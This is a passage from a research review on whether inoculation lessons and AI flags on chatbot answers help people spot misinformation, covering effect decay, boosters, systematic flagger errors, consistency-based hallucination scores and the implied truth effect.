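These effects are much larger than those on YouTube, but there are good reasons to doubt that the video caused all of the difference. Only about 12% of the people who received the advertisement watched enough of it to qualify, and they probably already cared more about manipulation, whereas the control group included people who would have swiped past. Fewer than 1% of users in either group answered the first poll. The researchers found that the gap was just as wide five months later, which would also be expected if it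 came from who chose to watch. The control group did worse than guessing on a question with only two answers, so the question itself may have misled people.

Instagram users who had watched the video were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%). Van der Linden and colleagues take this as a sign that inoculation can change behaviour. The same self-selection could explain the difference, and the link appeared below the poll, so these users had just been reminded.

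### What sharing leaves out

Neither platform study tested unprompted use, so neither contradicts the results from the simulated feed. But Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether they had recognised any manipulation, and sharing is a poor measure of recognition. Some people notice the manipulation but share the post anyway, to mock it or because they agree with it, while others miss the manipulation but never share anything. In three of the four experiments, at least half the participants shared none of the analysed posts, so the lesson could not have made them share less.

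*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that must hold before a lesson can change what a person shares. The person must already share misleading posts, and do so by mistake rather than out of partisan loyalty. They must then watch the lesson properly and come across another misleading post before the effect fades. Few people meet all these conditions. The researchers add that a successful lesson might lead people to scroll past misleading posts, which sharing data would not show.

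Researchers tried to measure real behaviour in two Twitter campaigns, which targeted 967,640 accounts with either an inoculation video or a control video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or reposted. However, at most about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video, because Twitter matched advertisements to accounts very imprecisely. If the inoculation video had made its viewers 10% less likely to repost emotional content, average reposting of such content across the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75%. The campaigns are therefore very weak evidence on whether the video works.

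Even that small amount of evidence depended on the length of the period analysed. When Roozenbeek and colleagues compared periods ranging from an hour to several days around the start of the second campaign, they found different and sometimes opposite "significant" effects. A field study that reports only one period deserves some suspicion.

Researchers can also test for unprompted use by having people write. In *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025) inoculated people against posts that stir up hostility towards political opponents. In three experiments with 3,276 people, the inoculated group said they were less likely to engage with such posts. In three more, with 1,878 people, inoculation had no detectable effect on the language people used when they wrote about the topic. This fits the view that a lesson helps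 most when a question reminds people of it, although keeping hostility out of one's own writing is a different skill from spotting it in someone else's.

A better test would let people browse freely with a button for reporting misleading posts, then ask them which posts had seemed manipulative. People who reported few manipulative posts but could identify them when asked would either not have noticed the manipulation while browsing or not have been motivated to report it. Those who could not identify the posts when asked would either not have learned the lesson or have already forgotten it.

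### How quickly the effect fades

In the simulated feed, people needed the lesson within minutes of the video. Most readers would need it days or months later.

The benefit of training may last longer when people are tested regularly. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) had people play either *Bad News* or Tetris and then rate headlines. In an experiment with 151 people, who took further tests at regular intervals, the benefit of *Bad News* lasted at least three months. In another experiment, with 194 people and no regular tests, the benefit had faded after two months and was no longer statistically significant. The systematic review *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation* also concludes that lasting effects depend on repetition and regular testing, but it relies heavily on these same experiments.

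This pattern suggested that taking the tests was helping people retain the training. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*. Some people rated social media posts straight after watching an inoculation video, while others did no rating until two days later. After 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who had not were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment, using a game, gave very similar results.

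With about 120 people in each group, the 95% interval around 0.01 runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.26, so a small benefit might have survived. Still, the gap between the two groups is large, given that rating the posts took only a few minutes. Capewell and colleagues found evidence in the game experiment that the immediate test works by strengthening people's memory of the lesson. Leder and colleagues gave their players practice with feedback, which still helped a week later and may have worked partly in the same way.

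Many experiments on how long training lasts have measured the combined effect of a lesson and a practice session. An advertisement or a label on a news site includes no practice, so its effect may fade much sooner.

Capewell and colleagues also showed some people unrelated videos alongside the lesson and found no sign that these weakened it. Extra posts did seem to cancel the benefit in the simulated feed, but they surrounded the material people had to judge, not the lesson. Distraction may therefore do little harm to learning a lesson but still stop people from noticing when to use it.

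*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, which followed the effects of a text, a game and a video for about a month. For the text and the game, each trained person took only one test afterwards, so practice from repeated testing could not prolong the effect. The table gives the advantage over a control group as d, with 95% intervals in brackets.

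| Training | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate misinformation | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | Not reliable |
| Video on emotional language, with an immediate test | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | Not measured | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) |

The video's effect seems to last best, but everyone in that experiment rated posts immediately after watching. When the researchers left out both that immediate test and any reminder, the effect was no longer reliable within two weeks.

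The text lost about half its effect in eight days. If it had kept halving at that rate, only 0.07 would have remained after 29 days, but the researchers measured 0.28. People seem to forget quickly at first and more slowly later, as they do with most things they learn. Maertens and colleagues found no sign of the delayed resistance that McGuire had suspected, but his guess was about new arguments, which they did not test.

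The text is also weak evidence of how long a skill lasts. Its readers learned that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing climate change, and were warned about a misleading petition that disputes this. The researchers then showed everyone the petition and asked what percentage of climate scientists agree. Someone who remembered the figure from the text could do well without being able to recognise any other misleading claim. The game and the video are closer comparisons for bias labels and AI flags, and without practice their effects had become small or undetectable within two weeks.

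The figures for the game cover only misleading posts, so a fall in d from 0.78 to 0.24 could mean that people had lost a skill or that their suspicion had worn off. The video experiment's results are easier to interpret because it used both manipulative and neutral posts.

### Reminders

Maertens and colleagues also tested boosters, short reminders given eight or nine days after the first lesson. In the video experiment, one group watched the original video again. A second group watched a "threat" video, which had emotional music and a warning about manipulation but didn't explain how manipulation works. A third watched a "memory" video, which explained the technique again without the warning.

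| Booster | Advantage over the control group after 29 days |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) |
| Original video again | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) |
| Threat video | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Memory video | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) |

The memory video was clearly the most effective booster, and the other two added almost nothing. The video's lead over no booster is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

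Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main reason why effects last. Across their experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson also resisted misinformation better. But watching the original video again improved scores on a memory quiz at least as much as the memory video did (d = 0.33 against 0.27), yet it barely helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. Remembering what a video contained may not be enough to use it. People who pay close attention may also remember more and judge better without the better memory causing the better judgement.

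The threat video did not make people more motivated to resist misinformation (d = 0.02), so the experiment cannot show whether more motivation would have helped.

Boosters had less clear benefits for the other formats. After 29 days, the effect was 0.48 for people who had read the text twice and 0.28 for those who had read it once, but the difference was not reliable (p = .085). A short follow-up game improved people's memory of *Bad News* but did not reliably improve their ratings. That experiment had about 135 people in each group instead of the planned 220, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

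In the video experiment, about 60% of participants dropped out before the final test. Dropout rates were similar across groups, so they probably did not cause the differences between boosters. But those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious, and the average viewer may forget faster.

### What this predicts for flags

AI flags could act as boosters. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might see a flag about an invented reference one week and another the next, about as far apart as the lesson and the booster in the video experiment. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used AI flags.

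If the comparison holds, a flag's effect should depend on its content. A note explaining why a reference looks invented is like the memory video, which helped. A general disclaimer is like the threat video, which added almost nothing. A coloured highlight also gives readers no explanation.

In the immediate tests, people had to apply the lesson themselves, whereas a flag, even one with an explanation, gives them the answer before they have tried. A system that sometimes asked users to find the error before revealing it would be closer to what worked in the experiments, but many would find this irritating in the middle of a job.

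Flags may help users less with noticing than with remembering. In the evidence here, a lesson mostly failed to change what people did while browsing a mixed feed. People who use chatbots for work also see a mixture, with sound answers, harmless slips and several kinds of serious error. This suggests that a user absorbed in finishing a report, whom nobody has asked to judge anything, may apply little or nothing of what the flags taught.

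Chatbot users may do better than people scrolling through a feed, partly because they have more at stake. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing can lose a client, whereas someone who shares a manipulative tweet usually faces no consequences. Flags also appear in the same window as the unflagged errors, which may help users to connect the two. But relying on the AI might erode the skills that users need for checking it.

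A well-timed reminder might get people to use their training. Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments by Gordon Pennycook's team in which inoculation and a prompt to think about accuracy improved people's judgment only when combined. But Roozenbeek and colleagues, in their paper on the Twitter campaigns, say the effect of a single prompt lasts only between a few seconds and an hour. A reminder that appears just before a user sends a document would therefore be more likely to work than one at the start of the working day.

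If asked to check an answer, users who stopped seeing flags a month ago might still have an advantage of d = 0 to 0.2 over people who never saw any. The upper end assumes they practised finding errors themselves while they had the flags. The advantage is probably smaller when nobody asks them to check.

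## What readers can learn from a model's flags when the flags are imperfect

Those estimates come from lessons that researchers wrote and checked themselves. The flags on a chatbot's answers come from a model, which will miss some failures and flag some sound statements. The harm to learning depends less on how many mistakes the model makes than on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

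In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100 faulty answers. Sixty are vague, and 40 are confident fabrications, such as a precise citation of a court case that does not exist. Two flaggers each catch 58 of the 100.

| Flagger | Vague failures caught (of 60) | Fabrications caught (of 40) | Vague share of the failures it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 42 at random | About 35 | About 23 | 60% |
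| Misses mostly fabrications | 54 | 4 | 93% |

The two flaggers have the same hit rate. Users of the random one see flags on vague answers and fabrications in their true proportions, so they can learn that failures take both forms. Users of the systematic one see flags on 54 vague answers and only 4 fabrications, and would reasonably conclude that failures look vague. This leaves them badly prepared for the 42 unflagged failures, 36 of which are fabrications.

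Random misses only reduce the number of examples. Random false alarms do more harm, because they mix sound answers in with the faulty ones. Suppose 60% of faulty answers are vague but only 20% of sound ones are, and a flagger catches 70% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones, whatever their wording. With 100 answers of each kind, 48% of the flagged answers would be vague, against 32% of the unflagged ones. Flagged answers would still be vague more often, but a statistician would need about seven times as many examples to detect the difference as with perfect flags. If only 2% of answers were faulty, the figures would be 22% and 20%, a difference nobody would notice. Readers can therefore learn the category from flags with random errors only if false alarms are few compared with real failures.

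Human labels contain both kinds of error too. The five students who labelled the BABE sentences often disagreed, but a majority vote removes much of the random error. If each annotator were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Voting cannot remove an error that all five share. For example, BABE's annotators judged single sentences, so their labels could not show readers that an article had left out one side's reply.

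In Spinde and colleagues' first study, readers may have learned almost as much from the AI labels as from the human labels, even though the classifier made mistakes. We would expect this if the mistakes had no strong pattern.

### Whether people keep a model's errors

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens when the mistakes do have a pattern. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For about half the participants, more dark cells than light meant that the patient was ill, and for the rest it meant the opposite. Everyone had to pass a practice test.

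Some participants then saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each picture, supposedly from an AI. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells, although people could see the correct answer for those ten without much difficulty. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the labels misjudged an average of 2.21 of these ten pictures, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't.

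The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people, added a phase without the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

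People kept about half of the AI's errors in one experiment and nearly all of them in the other. They made almost no mistakes on other pictures, so carelessness cannot explain this. People who had first judged 40 pictures well on their own followed the AI's errors as often as people who had the AI from the start.

People also carried the error over to new cases. Some pictures in the phase without the AI had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule could not classify them. People who had worked with the AI put more of these in the category the AI had wrongly used for the similar pictures. In the second experiment they did so for an average of 2.91 of the five pictures, against 2.15 for people who had not worked with the AI. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

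Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to return to their own judgment after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. The drop from 35% to 18% fits the first explanation, while the third experiment, where errors hardly fell, looks more like the second. Both experiments tested people immediately after the AI was switched off, so we can't tell from them whether the errors would have lasted until the next day. Scores also varied widely between people, and a minority probably made most of the errors.

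Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had spotted errors in its advice, as did about 81% of all participants in the third.

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), used three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 participants, to test whether a warning helps. The table again shows errors on the pictures that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

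| Experiment | What people heard about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
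| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, a planned replication, it barely changed how often people followed the AI's wrong advice. Once the AI was off, the warned group made more errors than people who had never used it (15% against 6%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .485). Vicente and Matute take the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the warning protected people. But they corrected that p-value for comparisons among nine averages, and without the correction it would be about .04, so the warned group probably did keep some of the AI's error.

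In the third experiment, unwarned participants who had spotted errors estimated the AI's error rate at 19.3% on average, close to the true 16.7%. But knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not tell them where it was wrong. A disclaimer that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has the same limitation.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves in a range of domains beyond this task.

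Users of flags might adopt even more of a model's errors than Vicente and Matute's participants did, because those participants already knew the correct rule, while someone who learns what a failure looks like mainly from flags has no such rule. However, the AI in these experiments explicitly labelled the sick patients it missed "negative", whereas a flagger that misses a fabrication shows nothing, which may influence people less.

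### How span-level flags are made

Real flaggers do make systematic errors, and some of these result from how researchers build them. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the uncertainty of each span of an answer, where a span is a stretch of text that makes a single claim. In the paper's example, a model writes that Marie Curie "was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", when the correct year is 1903. The system should give "Polish physicist" a low uncertainty score and "1901" a high one, so that an interface can highlight only the date.

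To produce training data, the researchers first have a language model answer a question. They then have it answer the same question 20 more times with some randomness added, so that the wording and content can vary. A second model splits the original answer into claims and compares each claim with the 20 new answers. The claim's uncertainty score is:

u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

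If 3 of the new answers also said 1901, 13 gave another year, and 4 did not mention the year, the score would be 13/16, or 0.81. Producing 20 extra answers every time would be slow and expensive, so the researchers train a small network to predict the score from the language model's internal activity while it writes a single answer.

No step in this process checks the answers against an outside source. The score only measures whether the model's answers agree with each other. If the model gives the same wrong year in all 21 answers, the score is 0, the same as for a well-established fact. Asking one model 20 times is like asking one annotator 20 times, which averages out the annotator's occasional lapses but doesn't correct their fixed misconceptions.

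To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues had five people check 2,000 claims against reliable sources, without knowing the scores.

| Uncertainty score | Claims | False, according to the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% |

The score is clearly informative. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would flag 291 claims, of which 77.7% were false. But 8.6% of the claims below the cut-off were also false, which is about 147 claims, or 39% of all the false ones. Zhang and colleagues call these errors confident hallucinations. The term best fits the roughly 90 false claims that scored below 0.2, because a score just under 0.5 still means considerable disagreement. "Confident" here refers to repetition, not tone, so a model can make such an error in a carefully qualified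 sentence.

The false alarms also have a pattern. The researchers examined 45 true claims with high scores and found that the model's 20 answers had contradicted one another in 40 cases, so the model was uncertain about facts it happened to get right.

Users could learn from these flags where the model is more likely to make things up. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, the model did so about three times as often when writing about obscure people as about famous ones. A user who saw many flags on the biographies of minor officials might start to check such details without help. Users would learn little from the flags about errors that the model makes every time, which probably include popular misconceptions.

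### How accurate current flags are

Those figures are for the score from 20 answers. The faster network that predicts this score performs slightly worse. The table shows what would happen if each method flagged the most uncertain fifth of the claims, calculated from the error rates Zhang and colleagues report.

| Method | Flagged claims that are false | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' network | 51% | 55% |
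| Probabilities of single words | 32% | 35% |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 27% | 29% |
| Flagging at random | 19% | 20% |

The highlights tested by Bo and colleagues were also based on the probabilities of single words, so participants saw flags from one of the weaker methods. Even the best method here misses nearly half the false claims. These results come from a fairly small open model with 14 billion parameters, and the accuracy of flags could be higher or lower on a leading commercial model.

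Automatic labels for news bias now agree fairly well with those of expert annotators. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) had several language-model agents debate whether a sentence was biased, and gave no weight to accusations without evidence from the text. This method reached an F1 of 0.834 on BABE, averaged over the biased and neutral categories, without training on labelled sentences. *HierBias* (2026), a classifier trained for the task, reached 0.853.

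These scores are only a little higher than the 0.814 that Spinde and colleagues' first study reported on the same dataset for the classifier behind its AI labels, although the scoring methods differ slightly. That classifier used a language model from 2019, and models have improved greatly since then, so the limit probably lies in the dataset's labels, on which the annotators often disagreed. A higher score would not necessarily make a model's flags better for teaching, because a model that matched BABE's labels perfectly would also miss any bias that the annotators missed.

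Models agree less with annotators when the news and the annotators change. In *HierBias*'s comparison, an earlier classifier scored 0.831 on BABE but 0.738 on another collection, BASIL, and the other models also scored lower on BASIL. Joshi and colleagues' system, which judged whole articles, correctly classified 75% of them as extremely partisan or not.

Identifying what is wrong with a passage is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *BAIT* (2026) tested how well six current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, could name the cognitive biases that news articles may trigger in readers. After seeing ten worked examples, the models had F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.69, not far below the 0.745 for agreement between two human annotators. But no model named exactly the right set of biases in more than 13% of articles, whereas the annotators agreed on the full set in 36%.

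This is a serious weakness in a teaching tool. If a model flags a manipulative passage but gives the wrong reason, an ordinary accuracy test would still count the flag as a hit, while a reader relying on the explanation would learn the wrong category. The human figure of 36% suggests that the problem lies partly in the categories, so readers might learn more reliably from a flag that quoted the slanted words beside a neutral version without naming a bias.

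### Whether better models make old cues obsolete

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that vary when a model answers the same question again from errors that it repeats every time. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but the repeated ones stayed about as common or became more common. All four types of detection method in the study struggled with the repeated errors.

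A flagger that depends on disagreement could therefore catch a shrinking share of failures even if the flagger stayed the same. Suppose it catches 90% of varying errors and 10% of repeated ones. If a model made 60 varying errors and 40 repeated ones, the flagger would catch 58% of them. If a newer model made 20 varying errors and the same 40 repeated ones, the flagger would catch 37%. Better detection could offset this. The study found that different models often make different repeated errors, and that adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection considerably.

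Cues people have learned can lose value in the same way. The table below uses invented numbers for a user who questions every vague answer and no others. Each model gives 1,000 answers, 90 of which are vague but sound.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and vague | 60 | 10 |
| Faulty and fluent | 40 | 40 |
| Failures the user catches | 60% | 20% |
| Suspicions that are right | 40% | 10% |

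The newer model makes half as many errors, but the user's rule has become nearly useless, and the user couldn't tell this from the answers. None of these studies followed users from an older model to a newer one, so we don't know how quickly real cues stop working. The techniques in *Bad News* should stay useful for longer, because emotional language will influence people whatever software writes it.

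### Failures that look like correct answers

Emotional manipulation has to appear in the wording, because that is how it affects the reader. But a model can write a false reference to a 2014 court case that looks just like a true one, including the page number, because it learned the form from real references.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of chatbots. About two thirds of the users had noticed hallucinations. Of these, 58% said poor content was the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One wrote that the answers "were inconsistent or simply wrong".

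These cues describe the hallucinations that people caught. A user who accepted a well-written fabrication does not know it was false and cannot report it in a survey. Personal experience is therefore also a systematic flagger, because people notice the clumsy errors and learn to expect others like them. Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition when checking is not feasible, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence.

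The same bias affects decisions about when to check. In the survey, 38% of users said they always verify a chatbot's answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some selective users check when an answer seems odd or unclear, so a convincing fabrication would not prompt them to check.

Repetition can mislead people too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. An uncertainty score based on repeated answers also treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so people who rely on repetition would miss the same errors as the score does, which are the ones the model repeats.

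### What happens when people check

Readers can check an answer without an outside source by comparing its parts with one another. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. In one wrong answer, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

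People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Contradictions were a helpful cue, but most people missed or ignored them. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three questions, so those questions may also have been easier to get right. Nine of the 12 wrong explanations contained no contradiction, so checking only for contradictions would have missed most of the errors.

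Links to sources allow a stronger check. When the AI gave an answer without an explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Readers therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which suggests that a fluent but mistaken explanation could also make a bad flag more convincing.

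Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they also spent about a minute longer on each question. They still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, so opening a source is evidently only part of checking an answer.

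In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw no search results, another saw Google's top three results, and a third group had to run a search themselves.

| Search results | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
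|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Shown automatically | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Found by the participant | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap in trust between correct answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the page showed the results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People who searched also trusted correct answers more, so they had not just become more suspicious overall. Researchers often struggled to produce both effects in earlier inoculation experiments.

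Even so, the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint of the scale. The conditions were also favourable, since about 91% of the search results included a correct answer. Someone who searches for an invented court case has a different problem, because they find nothing and have to decide whether the case is fictional or just obscure.

### Teaching a check instead of a cue

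These results favour teaching people a procedure for checking factual errors. A check does not depend on how a false statement reads, so it can work on fabrications that a flagger misses and on errors from future models. People also need fewer examples to learn it. In the example with 100 faulty answers, four flagged fabrications are far too few to show users how common fabrications are, but they might be enough to show how to catch one if each flag described the search that exposed it, such as "No case with this name appears in the court's database."

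The main objection is that people have to know when to start checking. The type of claim is a better trigger than whether a claim looks suspicious, because suspicion depends on the same unreliable cues as before. Anyone can recognize a citation, even though they can't tell whether it is false just by reading it. A lawyer could follow the rule "look up every case before relying on it" without doubting any particular case.

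Checking every claim would take too long. If an answer made 20 claims and each check took about a minute, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the user would lose most of the time the chatbot had saved. A workable rule would be to check only claims that are easy to look up and harmful to get wrong, such as drug doses, quotations and legal references.

The check also has to be independent. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" may expose an error that varies from one answer to the next, but not one that the model repeats. Asking a different model is better, since models often differ in the errors they repeat. Checking the original document is better still.

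Teaching cues is still the right approach for biased wording, because the fault is in the words and no database lists it. Readers can also use a simple procedure, such as rewriting a sentence in neutral terms and seeing what disappears. They can catch some faulty reasoning from the text alone, but not all of it. For example, a reader can recalculate Brazil's share of the population from the figures in the answer, but may need expert knowledge to notice that a medical argument has ignored another possible cause.

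Nobody in these experiments learned a checking procedure from flags and then had to use it without them. Kim and colleagues gave people the links, and Nahar and colleagues told one group to search. Most people never clicked on a source, which suggests that teaching the steps will be easier than getting people to follow them. Better models could make this harder, because as errors become rarer, users will more often check and find nothing.

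## How readers treat unflagged text and what they can do once flags are gone

Nobody can check every claim in a chatbot's answers, and flags seem to let users look up only the flagged passages and trust the rest. Whether this is sensible depends on how many faults the flagger misses. Relying on flags may also make users worse over time at deciding for themselves what to check, because they get less practice.

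### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 American presidential election, Facebook began tagging some false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what circulates online, so most false stories would have no tag. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked how readers would interpret a missing tag. It could mean that nobody had checked the story, or that somebody had checked it and found nothing wrong. Readers who assume the second will trust untagged false stories more than if Facebook had tagged nothing, which is the effect in the paper's title.

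In the first study, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no tags, while the rest saw the tag on six of the false headlines. In the second study, 1,568 people who sometimes share political content said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. The warning in this study was much more obvious, with "FALSE" stamped in red across the pictures of 12 of the 16 false headlines.

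| Headline | Study 1: perceived accuracy (0 to 1) | Study 2: would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| False, control group | 0.220 | 29.8% |
| False, with a warning | 0.187 | 16.1% |
| False, no warning, but others had one | 0.229 | 36.2% |
| True, control group | 0.530 | 40.9% |
| True, no warning, but others had one | 0.542 | 44.5% |

In the first study, the effect on untagged false headlines was tiny, and detectable only because the study had more than 126,000 ratings. In the second, it was substantial. The stamps reduced people's willingness to share stamped headlines by 13.7 percentage points, but raised their willingness to share false headlines left unstamped by 6.4 points.

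In the second study, the researchers also tested a remedy. For a third group, they added a "TRUE" stamp to 12 of the 16 true headlines, so it was clear that nobody had checked the headlines without a stamp. This group's willingness to share the unstamped false headlines was 26.9%, slightly below the control group's. The share of people who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines was 38.3% with "FALSE" stamps alone, but only 16.0% with both stamps.

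### When it is reasonable to trust unflagged text

It is often right to trust unflagged text more. If p is the base rate, H the flagger's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, the chance that an unflagged item is faulty is:

p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The share of unflagged items that are faulty is below the base rate whenever the flagger flags a larger share of faulty items than of sound ones. The table shows the result for flaggers that never flag a sound item.

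| Base rate | Flagger catches 75% | Flagger catches 50% | Flagger catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The top row covers both of Pennycook and colleagues' studies, in which half of all the headlines were false. In the first, warnings appeared on half the false headlines, so 6 of the 18 headlines without a warning were false. In the second, warnings appeared on three quarters of the false headlines, so 4 of the 20 without a warning were false. People were therefore right to trust a headline more when it had no warning, and the second study's instructions told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. In that study, the extra trust was justified for 16 of the 20 headlines without a warning, but the 4 false ones benefited from it too.

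The rule fails when the flagger catches few faults. If it catches 10% of them, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that the text is sound. Chatbot users can't easily find out which column of the table applies to them, because they see the flags but not the faults that were missed.

A flagger can also be good at catching one kind of fault and bad at catching another. The flagger with systematic errors in the earlier example caught 58 of 100 faulty answers but only 4 of the 40 fabrications. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's court citations are invented. A user who knows only the overall hit rate of 58% would put the risk for an unflagged citation at 4.5%. The true risk is 9.1%, barely below the 10% risk with no flagger. Users need to know how often the flagger misses this kind of error, but few products are likely to include that information.

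Warnings can even increase the total belief in falsehoods. If a warning lowers belief in a false headline by w, and each false headline without one gains u, the two effects cancel out when the share of false headlines with a warning is:

u / (w + u)

Based on the figures for false headlines, this threshold is 21% in the first study and 32% in the second. Pennycook and colleagues put it at about a third. In the comparison of detection methods, highlights based on the probabilities of single words would have caught 35% of the false claims, which is only slightly higher. This is a loose comparison, though, because the threshold comes from political headlines, and u should shrink if people know that most items go unchecked.

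None of this work tested what happens when the flagger disappears, for instance because a user switches to a different chatbot. An unflagged passage is then as likely to contain an error as any other, and someone who still reads the missing flag as reassurance will be too trusting. Readers in the first bias-label study did not make this mistake. If they had kept treating unhighlighted sentences as neutral, they would have called nothing biased in the test phase and scored close to zero. But about half the sentences in the teaching phase had been highlighted, so it was obvious when the highlights were gone. If a chatbot flags only one sentence in fifty, a page without flags looks normal, and users may not notice that the flagging has stopped.

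### Tests with labels on AI-generated content

Several recent experiments have tested for the same effect with labels that mark an image as AI-generated. Unlike flags, these labels show how an image was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true, so a reader who takes a missing label as a sign of truth is making a worse inference than readers in the Facebook studies did.

Some readers do make it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts and asked whether they believed each claim. Half the claims were false. Half the images were AI-generated, split equally between true and false claims, so a label didn't indicate whether a claim was true. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and the last saw labels that were wrong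 for a third of the images.

People still used the labels to judge whether claims were true. They rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image, compared with 82.1% when the image had no label. But the labels also led them to believe fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with ordinary photographs, which had no label. Belief in true claims with ordinary photographs did not change. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels than without (a d′ of 0.41 against 0.47, p = .046), and their response bias was about the same.

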